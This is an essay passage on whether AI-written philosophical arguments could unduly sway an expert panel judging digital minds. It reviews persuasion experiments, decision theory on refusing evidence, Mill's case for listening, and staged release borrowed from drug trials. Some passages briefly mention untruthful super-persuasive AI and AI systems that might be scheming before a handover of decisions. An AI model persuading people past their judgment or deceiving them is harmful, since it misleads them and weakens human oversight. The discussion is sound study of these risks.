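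People may also adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong, and let them consult an AI that the researchers had secretly made accurate on some puzzles and faulty on others. Accurate advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice left them worse off than people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also raised their confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

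Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. In an experiment with incentives for correct answers, the rate of rejecting faulty advice more than doubled, from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants still failed to reject most of the faulty advice.

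The panel's members have strong reasons to get the answer right, and they have a week instead of a minute, so they will probably surrender less than these participants did. But they can't check a premise about moral weight the way they could rework a logic puzzle.

The experiments closest to the panel's problem concern moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In one experiment, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of AI-written advice that favored either the selfish or the generous option. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy made no detectable difference,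 even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the next experiment, 490 people first watched an AI give advice on other problems, which was sensible for half of them and ridiculous for the rest. For example, when one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the AI recommended daily interpretive dance. People who had seen the ridiculous advice trusted the AI less but were about as likely as the others to follow its next recommendation.

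A final experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. Some participants got good reasons, some got a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and others got absurd reasons, such as the claim that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it. The researchers think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

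If the panel works the same way, its members may be agreeing with the AI's verdict while the ten pages add little more than an appearance of respectability. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the "good" reasons in the laptop case, such as the usefulness of an extra $100, were so obvious that most participants could have thought of them unaided, whereas a strong philosophical argument gives readers something they hadn't thought of. Second, participants had nothing at stake and spent minutes on the question, which makes deference a sensible way to save effort.

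A cautious panel could still ask the system for the best case on each side without asking for its verdict. This would reduce deference to that verdict, although the system could reveal it by writing a better case for one side.

### Do warnings help?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels.

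Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which some participants read a general warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their attitude or belief. The warning gave them some protection. In one study, another group also learned the AI's specific motives.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy positions on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and showed its exact instructions. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

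A plausible explanation is that people resist better when they know what effect a text is meant to have on them, while knowing who wrote it doesn't help much. This doesn't easily explain why the warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments. Perhaps participants couldn't resist because they saw suggested endings to their own sentences rather than an argument, and it is harder to argue with something you seem to be writing yourself.

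Even warnings that work would have limited use for the panel. Its AI system may not intend to persuade, so a card warning that it does could be false. The accurate warning would then be something like "this system is trying to help you and may be wrong", which no experiment described here tested.

A warning can make readers more suspicious without making them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose that without a warning, readers accept 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, and that a warning lowers these figures to 50% and 20%. Such a warning helps if accepting a bad argument is much worse than rejecting a good one, but otherwise it could do harm. On questions about digital minds, both mistakes could be terrible. Researchers could find out whether a warning improves readers' judgment or only makes them more suspicious by adding it to a quiz with right and wrong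 answers. Measuring a drop in persuasion wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In similar experiments with American voters, about a third remained, according to the researcher David Rand in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand said that social scientists comparatively rarely find any effect a month later.

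The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after discussing policy, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months. The team hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the best evidence available on how AI persuasion fades.

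So about a seventh of the AI's effect survived, after a fifteen-minute conversation. This is partly good news for the panel, since a ten-month waiting period should let much of an argument's immediate force fade. But the force of a sound argument would probably fade too, so members who wait and then vote from memory may drift back to their old views even if those views were wrong.

Two results show less fading, both in cases where the AI weakened a belief. In a 2024 experiment that Landes and colleagues recount, short conversations with ChatGPT lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the researchers saw no significant change in that drop two months later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to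 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

It may be easier to remove a conviction permanently than to instill a new one. Two findings aren't enough to establish this, and the effects in the other experiments could have faded for other reasons. If it is true, though, the part of the panel's ten pages with the most lasting effect would be page seven's attack on the members' alarm about a billion copies. A year later, they might have forgotten the argument for counting digital minds equally but still distrust the alarm that had made them doubt that argument.

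Panel members will also have more than one conversation. Suppose that each conversation moves someone 13 points, that 40% of any movement survives a month, and that the movements simply add up. Someone who has one conversation a month would level off about 22 points from where they started, and someone who has one a week at more than 60. The second figure is surely too high, because people run out of room on the scale and get tired of hearing the same case. The eight-week field experiment also shows that repeated exposure can add up to almost nothing if each exposure is weak. But a study of how the effect of one conversation fades can't establish what happens to people who return to an argument every week, write about it and teach it to others.

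### Moral and philosophical arguments

One small study suggests that AI can move moral judgments for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, for example a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgment and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings of the cases assigned to the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

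The study's design could make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, but ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, because someone who gives an unusually high rating once will usually give a lower one the next time. The neutral cases wouldn't show this drift, since high and low ratings there average out. The researchers say that further analyses ruled it out, but a larger study that picked the direction at random would be more convincing. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect hadn't faded yet.

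The best evidence on whether philosophical arguments change behavior comes from a study that did not involve AI. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,143 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. In the meat group, 43% agreed that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29% in the charity group.

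A drop of seven percentage points is impressive for one class on a habit that most people enjoy. It means philosophy can change what people do when nobody is asking them about it. But the researchers couldn't say which part of the teaching caused the drop. It could have been the argument, the video, or the influence of classmates who had started to feel guilty.

### Does expertise protect people?

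The moral philosophers on the panel may be good at resisting bad arguments, because they have spent their careers looking for holes in arguments. The debating experiments didn't test this, because the experts in them did the persuading and the audience was members of the public. An AI that persuades that audience better than a world champion debater does might still fail to change the champion's mind.

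Some indirect evidence suggests that ability and knowledge help people resist AI influence. In the puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people with higher fluid intelligence, and people who enjoy thinking hard, surrendered to the AI less. In the debating experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show that the better-informed participants moved less overall.

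The direct evidence about philosophers is discouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed professional philosophers and others a series of moral cases in different orders. The order shouldn't matter, but it changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, without their knowing it.

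In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), researchers tried to reduce the effects by making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case, but the effects were no smaller. They were also no smaller among philosophers who reported having a stable prior opinion or expertise on that specific issue.

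These cases included versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Many philosophers have thought about this problem for years. If the order of the cases still affects their judgments, it could easily affect a panel thinking about digital minds for the first time. Members who first read about one digital mind pleading not to be deleted, then about a billion copies voting, might settle on a different principle from members who read the same pages in the reverse order.

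The panel could give each order to half its members and compare the two groups. With six people in each group, only a very large difference would stand out from ordinary disagreement, but the precaution takes almost no extra work.

A philosopher who is easily swayed by the order of examples might still be excellent at spotting an invalid step in an argument. So expertise probably helps most with flaws a reader can point to in the text, and least with influences that leave no visible mistake. Those influences worry me more here, because an AI system that answers objections well will have removed many of the visible mistakes before the panel starts reading.

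### What nobody has measured

None of these studies gave experts strong, unfamiliar philosophical arguments over several months and tracked their views. The longest exposure lasted eight weeks and consisted of hints to ordinary chatbot users. The ten-month follow-up came after 15-minute conversations. The philosophers answered questions about familiar kinds of cases, without an AI arguing against them.

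An argument's novelty could greatly increase or reduce its effect. Most people have heard the usual arguments about immigration or taxes and have some replies ready, but hardly anyone has a reply ready for an argument that an AI system has just invented, so it may move them further. People may also be slower to act on an argument that nobody they know has ever accepted. The evidence is weakest for new arguments, even though they are a large part of what would make AI philosophy valuable.

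Most of the experiments also used an AI instructed to persuade people of one side. An honest AI that accepts a wrong argument might be less persuasive, because it would volunteer objections, or more persuasive, because readers would see it doing so. The models are also getting old. The debating experiments included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the companies have since released stronger systems.

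The biggest gap may be that researchers don't usually record people's standards beforehand, as the panel could with its sealed records, and then check months later whether those have changed. They measure whether people changed their opinion, how much they trusted their partner, and sometimes what they did with their money. Measuring standards too would add only a few minutes to a survey.

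## Is it ever reasonable to refuse to hear an argument?

Staged exposure, unexposed groups and adversarial review all withhold an argument from some people, at least for a while, and limits on persuasive optimization keep everyone from seeing its most convincing version. This looks like a mistake under the standard theory of rational choice, because a perfectly rational person never does worse, on average, by learning something if learning it has no drawbacks of its own. The safeguards make sense only if the panel's members differ from that person in a relevant way, or if learning the argument does have drawbacks.

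### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof of this result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Good considers someone who has to choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write P(Hᵢ) for the probability of hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ for the value of act j if that hypothesis is true. The expected value of choosing now is

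maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The person could instead make a free observation first, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The expected value of looking and then choosing is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The two formulas differ in where the "max" appears. Someone who chooses now has to pick a single act to cover every possible result, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. Since they could still pick the same act every time, looking first can't have a lower expected value, and it has a higher one if some result would change the best choice.

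The proof needs several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking doesn't change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to check. When he needs it later, he is sure it's dry, but it has already been used.

The observation must also have no drawbacks of its own, and these are sometimes easy to miss. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. The summary is free, but reading it would spoil the novel. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual reply to supposed exceptions, which is that the information had a hidden drawback. The panel faces one too, since its members can't unread the ten pages. That is a reason to keep the argument from some members, but not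 from all of them.

The result also depends on which theory of choice people accept. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it is a sign of. Suppose a closed box contains a million dollars only if someone predicted that you would take it and leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would turn down a free look inside the closed box, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the million is missing. This exception probably doesn't affect the panel, because nobody is rewarding the panel according to a prediction.

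Good's most important assumption here is that the reasoner is certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects a captor to insert a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner therefore has an excellent reason to refuse the experiment, even if it is free.

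Skyrms also extends the theorem to people who change their minds just by thinking, which is closer to philosophy, since an argument may contain no new facts at all. The extension needs the person to trust their future opinion in a precise sense:

P(q | my final probability for q is r) = r

The panel could check this on Monday, before reading the argument, by asking, "If we found out now that we'll be convinced on Friday, would that make us more confident in its conclusion today?" Members who answer yes expect to learn something from the argument, while those who answer no expect it to change their minds without informing them, so Good's theorem gives them no reason to read it.

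### A worked example

Suppose the panel gives a 30% chance to the view that digital minds need legal protection. Acting on the view is worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without more information, acting has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the panel should do nothing.

An AI system now offers to write an argument for the view. The argument has an 80% chance of being convincing if the view is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The chance that the view is true and the argument is convincing is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that the view is false but the argument is still convincing is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A convincing argument should therefore raise the panel's confidence to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, which is enough to act on. Reading the argument is worth 0.24 − 0.14 = +0.10.

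If the system can produce a convincing argument for anything, a panel that knows this will stay at 30% and do nothing, but one that still assumes the 80% and 20% rates will act every time, at an expected value of −0.40.

| How often the argument convinces (view true / view false) | Does the panel know these rates? | Confidence after a convincing argument | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | Yes | 63% | +0.10 |
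| 100% / 100% | No, it assumes 80% / 20% | 63% | −0.40 |
| 100% / 100% | Yes | 30% | 0 |

The gullible panel would have done better to refuse, while the informed panel loses only the time it spends reading. So refusing makes most sense for people who expect an argument to convince them and don't expect to discount it enough afterward. Refusing can be the better choice even if the system sometimes fails to produce a convincing argument. If the system produces one for 80% of true views, a panel that acts on every convincing argument does worse by reading than by refusing when more than about 34% of false views also get one.

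Readers don't seem to automatically discount an AI's arguments when they know it is trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about nine points. The AI did much worse when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, so participants may have been right not to discount its arguments. In other experiments, disclosing an AI's intentions did make it less persuasive. But the panel would need to discount by the right amount, and in the table's last row that means ignoring the argument altogether.

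Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that Good's theorem may be false, and suggests instead that people should make their act depend on the answer to a question. The panel wants its decision to depend on whether digital minds need protection. If the system can argue convincingly for anything, reading its argument makes the decision depend on which conclusion somebody asked it to defend.

### Rejecting an argument without finding the flaw

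The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends dismissing some arguments even when the reader can't find anything wrong with them. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the case in three steps:

1. People can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even after meeting an argument against it in which every step seems compelling.
2. People should do whatever their knowledge gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
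3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

Fantl argues that if you know a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, so you should disregard the argument. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are the easy case, since people who can't find a flaw in them still know that things move. Fantl also applies the principle to disputed subjects, such as vaccines, global warming and the existence of God.

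A person can read an argument and still disregard it. In Fantl's sense, people are open-minded toward an argument if they are willing to become less confident in their own view after spending time on the argument, finding its steps compelling and failing to expose a flaw. Someone could study Zeno's arguments for a lifetime without being open-minded in this way. A panel member might likewise decide beforehand not to change their mind, and read the ten pages only to understand them. But this assumes that people control whether a text changes their views, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments described earlier didn't notice that their attitudes had shifted.

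Fantl also thinks an argument that neither can fault should sometimes move amateurs less than experts, because amateurs expect to be stumped. Ballantyne questions this in *Let Me Think About It More*. One worry, as Fantl reports it, is that an expert who couldn't fault the argument would lower their confidence, so perhaps the amateur should too. Fantl answers that the amateur can presume an expert would find the flaw, but may lose that protection on learning that an expert tried and failed. The panel has lost it, because its own moral philosophers tried for a week and failed. But if an AI can write arguments that stump experts whether or not the conclusion is true, the experts' failure is no more surprising than an amateur's and is equally weak evidence for the conclusion.

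The principle applies only to people who really know, and Fantl concedes that people who wrongly think they know will misuse it. Fantl compares the principle to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients can kill someone while trying to follow it.

This greatly limits which arguments the panel may dismiss. Its members can know that torturing people for entertainment is wrong, and can disregard even a brilliant argument that it isn't. None of them knows whether digital minds count equally, so they can't use Fantl's principle to dismiss the ten-page argument that they do. They might try to use it against one consequence of that argument, that a billion copies of a program could outweigh a country, but whether anyone knows this to be false is part of the dispute.

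### Knowing that you can't judge

A reader can have grounds for refusing to hear an argument without knowing anything about its conclusion. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog essay that Scott Alexander reposted in 2019, bases the refusal on what readers know about themselves. When he was younger, Alexander found the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. This ended when he read other eccentric historians who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he couldn't be a good judge of ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore further arguments.

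Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response when false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones (the last row of the table). According to the essay, 99% of people would do better not to take ideas seriously 99% of the time. Those figures are rhetorical, but many people do seem to protect themselves this way from salesmen and cults, often without being able to refute their arguments.

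Refusing to hear an argument is harder in philosophy. Alexander could fall back on a consensus of archaeologists, but moral philosophers have no consensus on digital minds. The panel would have to fall back on its members' existing beliefs, which may be no more reliable than the argument they refused to hear.

The panel could borrow Alexander's test, though. Before opening the ten pages, it could ask the same AI system to argue for four incompatible theories on another subject, such as what makes a life go well. At most one of the four can be right. If members find all four arguments convincing, at least three convincing arguments had false conclusions, which suggests a rate far above the 34% at which reading starts to hurt. The panel can therefore roughly measure its own gullibility without knowing which theory is right. The test might exaggerate the danger, because a system told to defend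 four theories may write arguments that it would never offer as its own opinion.

### When honest arguments lose their force

Ari Deller, a PhD candidate in philosophy at Cambridge, argues that AI could impose on everyone something similar to the helplessness Alexander chose about one subject. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Deller concludes that if highly persuasive AI arguments become common, people will have less justification for any belief they formed by following an argument.

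Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. It takes away the support for a belief without giving any reason to believe the opposite. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but you can't tell by looking. In the example, undercutting brings the panel back from 63% to 30%, but no lower.

Honest arguments can lose their value too. Suppose the panel receives some arguments from a system with the 80% and 20% rates and the rest from one that always convinces, and can't tell which is which. Once more than a fifth come from the second system, a convincing argument no longer raises the panel's confidence above 50%. A careful panel would then stop acting on any of the arguments, and the value to it of the honest system's arguments would fall from +0.10 to zero. Reliable labels would restore that value, so honest developers have a reason to want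 them, even though labels alone don't seem to make readers any harder to persuade.

Deller also expects motivated reasoning to get worse. Someone who wants to keep owning digital minds could get an excellent argument for it in seconds and would have little incentive to ask for one against it.

It is uncertain how soon any of this will happen. In the debating experiments, AI failed to persuade many of the people who disagreed with it. Stafford is more hopeful in *Language models are persuasive*, and expects people to lose trust in models that become unreliable. That seems plausible for factual claims but less so for philosophy, where mistakes are much harder to notice.

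### The case for listening

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against suppressing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may be mostly false but contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice and gradually stop understanding what it means. This last point counts against keeping even a wrong argument from the panel, since its members would be defending a position without knowing the strongest objection to it.

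Mill says you assume your own infallibility when you decide a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not when you feel certain. Fantl and Alexander defend readers who decide for themselves to refuse an argument, but under most of the safeguards, someone else makes that decision for them. Whoever makes it gains power over what others can think about, and *Sophistry on steroids* warns that persuasive AI could already let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments".

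Societies do accept some withholding of information. An American judge can keep relevant evidence from a jury when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. But the judge and both sides' lawyers know what the jury isn't hearing, and a higher court can review the ruling. Mill, too, allowed limits on when and where people speak. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. These examples leave some room for delaying an argument, but very little for suppressing it.

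Mill also relies on the fact that wrong opinions gradually give way to evidence and argument. The gap between 80% and 20% in the worked example represents this tendency. If the gap disappeared, much of Mill's case would fail, but the objection to deciding for others would remain.

New arguments have helped correct terrible moral errors, and withholding one can leave the victims of such an error without help. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, but he never published it because he feared the public's reaction. England hanged men for sodomy until 1835 and didn't even partly legalize sex between men until 1967. The essay wasn't published in full until 1978. Publishing it earlier might not have saved anyone, but the people with the most to gain from the argument had no say in his decision.

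*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name a society other than our own that didn't oppress people for irrelevant reasons, start unnecessary wars or approve of torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error.

Arguments have also led people into such errors. A law student who researched the history of eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent when the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and he gave no reasons. The student wonders whether Butler was just lucky. Someone who resists a bad argument without being able to fault it can look exactly like someone who resists a good one out of prejudice.

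### Letting AI decide

Bentham's Bulldog would go much further than letting people read AI philosophy, and give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values in response to good arguments. The essay argues that these systems could become more virtuous than people, much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. It also sets conditions that current systems don't meet. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, won't lock in their current values, and have already done well with less important decisions.

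The essay's estimates suggest that refusing to listen could forfeit most of the future's value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of a world run on the correct theory, and that a world without such guidance, which the essay expects if people stay in charge, would have less than 10% of that. If these guesses are right, accepting a wrong argument could also forfeit most of the future's value. For example, one theory of population counts only total welfare, while another says that adding a life makes the world better only if that life is good enough. The best possible future according to the first theory might contain vast numbers of barely happy beings and be actively bad according to the second.

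Even if people handed decisions over to AIs, they would first have to judge AI philosophy to decide whether the AIs were good enough. Bentham's Bulldog suggests philosophy benchmarks and surveys that ask professional philosophers whether AIs outperform the best humans. But an AI with enough appeal could do well in those surveys without being right. On a Forethought podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that letting AI systems evaluate themselves repeatedly would work well enough. Bentham's Bulldog also wants any early handover to be reversible, through a legal process that would let humans take back control. That would help only if people could still recognize that something had gone wrong.

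Another of the essay's arguments makes both reading and refusing seem less important. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore most unwelcome moral advice from AI, such as advice to take wild animal suffering seriously. If so, withholding such advice wouldn't lose much, and releasing it wouldn't be very dangerous. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment on everyday dilemmas, people readily followed AI moral advice, but doing so required no sacrifice. The class on the ethics of eating meat changed what students bought but left most of their habits intact.

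### What delay costs and who pays

The worked example leaves out one of the strongest reasons to listen, because it always values doing nothing at 0. If digital minds already exist and need protection, doing nothing harms them. If inaction is worth −1 when the view is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value is −0.3, and reading the honest system's argument is worth +0.34 instead of +0.10. Even the gullible panel facing a system that always convinces loses only 0.10, compared with 0.40 before. The case for refusing to hear arguments against the status quo therefore weakens as the harm it may be doing increases.

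The same reasoning shows when a delay is worthwhile. If a year of review would halve the share of false views that come with a convincing argument, from 20% to 10%, the value of reading would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 when inaction is harmless. If the decision matters for ten years, a one-year delay loses a tenth of that value and leaves about 0.15, which is still more than 0.10, so the review is worthwhile. If the decision matters for only two years, the delay leaves 0.085, and the panel should go ahead now. The review breaks even when the decision matters for about two and a half years, or almost six if inaction also does harm.

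Some decisions have to be made quickly. Bentham's Bulldog expects very rapid technological progress to force many hard choices in quick succession, perhaps faster than any human can make them. If a panel takes a year over a decision that others will make next month, it in effect accepts whatever they choose. Withholding an argument from careful readers is especially harmful in that case, because the people who act in the meantime may be less careful.

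Delay does little harm to the panel's members. If the argument is right, it harms digital minds, which have no seat on the panel and can't vote, or, when the argument is about wild animals, creatures that will never know anyone was deliberating. Acting too soon can also harm people, such as those who lose political power to a billion copies of an AI that turns out to feel nothing, but they can complain, hire lawyers and vote. A panel that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to wait too long.

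While the panel waits, the government could shift some of the burden of delay to the owners of digital minds by temporarily banning deletion. If the software allows it, owners could pause the minds, but they would have to pay for storage and would lose the minds' work. If the argument proved correct, the minds would have lost time but not their lives. Wild animals can't be paused, so a delay in their case does more harm.

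## What would showing an argument to a small group first reveal?

If the panel is going to wait anyway, it can use staged exposure, showing the argument to only a few readers at first to find out how it affects people. Hardly anyone has tried this with ideas. The best-developed version comes from drug trials, and a trial that went wrong in 2006 strongly influenced their rules.

### Lessons from a drug trial

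On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six got the drug and two got salt water, with infusions starting ten minutes apart. About an hour after receiving the drug, five of the six had severe headaches. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, though they all survived (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, 2006). The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals (Attarwala, *TGN1412*, 2010).

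The company had planned the trial in stages, with four groups of eight getting increasing doses and 14 days of observation between groups. But everyone in a group would get the drug on the same day. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found no compelling reason for that apart from speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. All six men had symptoms within 95 minutes of their infusions, so a two-hour pause after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five.

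The working party called such a pause a "proper interval", one long enough for problems to emerge before the next person gets the drug. The interval also has to allow for slow test results. The men's blood samples went to an outside laboratory, which analyzed them eight hours after the infusions, too late to guide the doctors.

*Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a report from the EU research news service CORDIS, says that British experts who reviewed the disaster recommended giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to only one person. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now treats this as normal practice for every new group. One person gets the drug, often alongside one who gets a placebo, and the researchers review the results before treating the rest. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in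 drug development* reports that the agency revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

*Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity* describes a later malaria drug trial in which the precaution worked. Eight groups of eight had already taken part, at doses of up to 1,800 milligrams. When the first two people in the next group had several short-lived adverse reactions at the 2,100-milligram stage, the safety committee decided not to enroll the other six.

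### A staged release for the panel's argument

With the ten pages on digital minds, a staged release might go like this:

1. An organizer picks ten readers who resemble the panel's members but have no vote on the decision.
2. Each reader privately records how confident they are in the conclusion, the best arguments on both sides, and how they have been sleeping and feeling.
3. The organizer publishes the stopping rules.
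4. One person reads the argument. If nothing worrying happens within a week, the other nine read it.
5. Interviewers see the readers regularly for three months.
6. A committee that hasn't read the argument examines the results and decides whether to continue.
7. A hundred new readers go through the same steps, and later a thousand. The interviewers stay in touch with the earlier readers throughout.

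The lengths of time are guesses, because nobody knows how soon a harmful argument's effects would appear. With three months for each group, the process takes more than nine months. The panel's own members might reasonably read the argument after the group of a hundred has finished, about six months in, and leave the group of a thousand for a public release.

The stopping rules are set before anyone starts reading because people who have read the argument may no longer want to stop. The European Medicines Agency expects trials with healthy volunteers to halt immediately after one serious reaction, or after two severe but less dangerous ones in the same group. Researchers must also specify in advance whether each halt is temporary or final. The panel's rules could halt the release if one reader needs urgent psychiatric care or two become unable to work.

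The agency lets researchers plan for a longer review if new data warrant it, but requires a formal amendment to shorten one. This rule would be even more useful for arguments, because the people asking for a shorter wait would often be those the argument had convinced.

### How much ten readers can tell you

Suppose all ten readers seem fine. If the argument visibly harms a proportion p of its readers, the chance that none of n readers shows any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

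p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of ten readers is harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 26%. An argument that harmed a quarter of its readers would still have roughly a 6% chance of harming none of the first ten.

For groups of more than 30, the simpler formula 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, is close enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to medical reviewers. It also advises them to ask, whenever researchers report no harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many people they followed for how long.

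*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If three of the ten readers are moral philosophers and none of the three is harmed, the exact formula still gives an upper limit of 63% for the harm rate among moral philosophers. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* works at any confidence level, so a panel could accept less certainty. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% reduces the limit for ten readers from 26% to 15%, but the panel will wrongly rule out the true rate more often.

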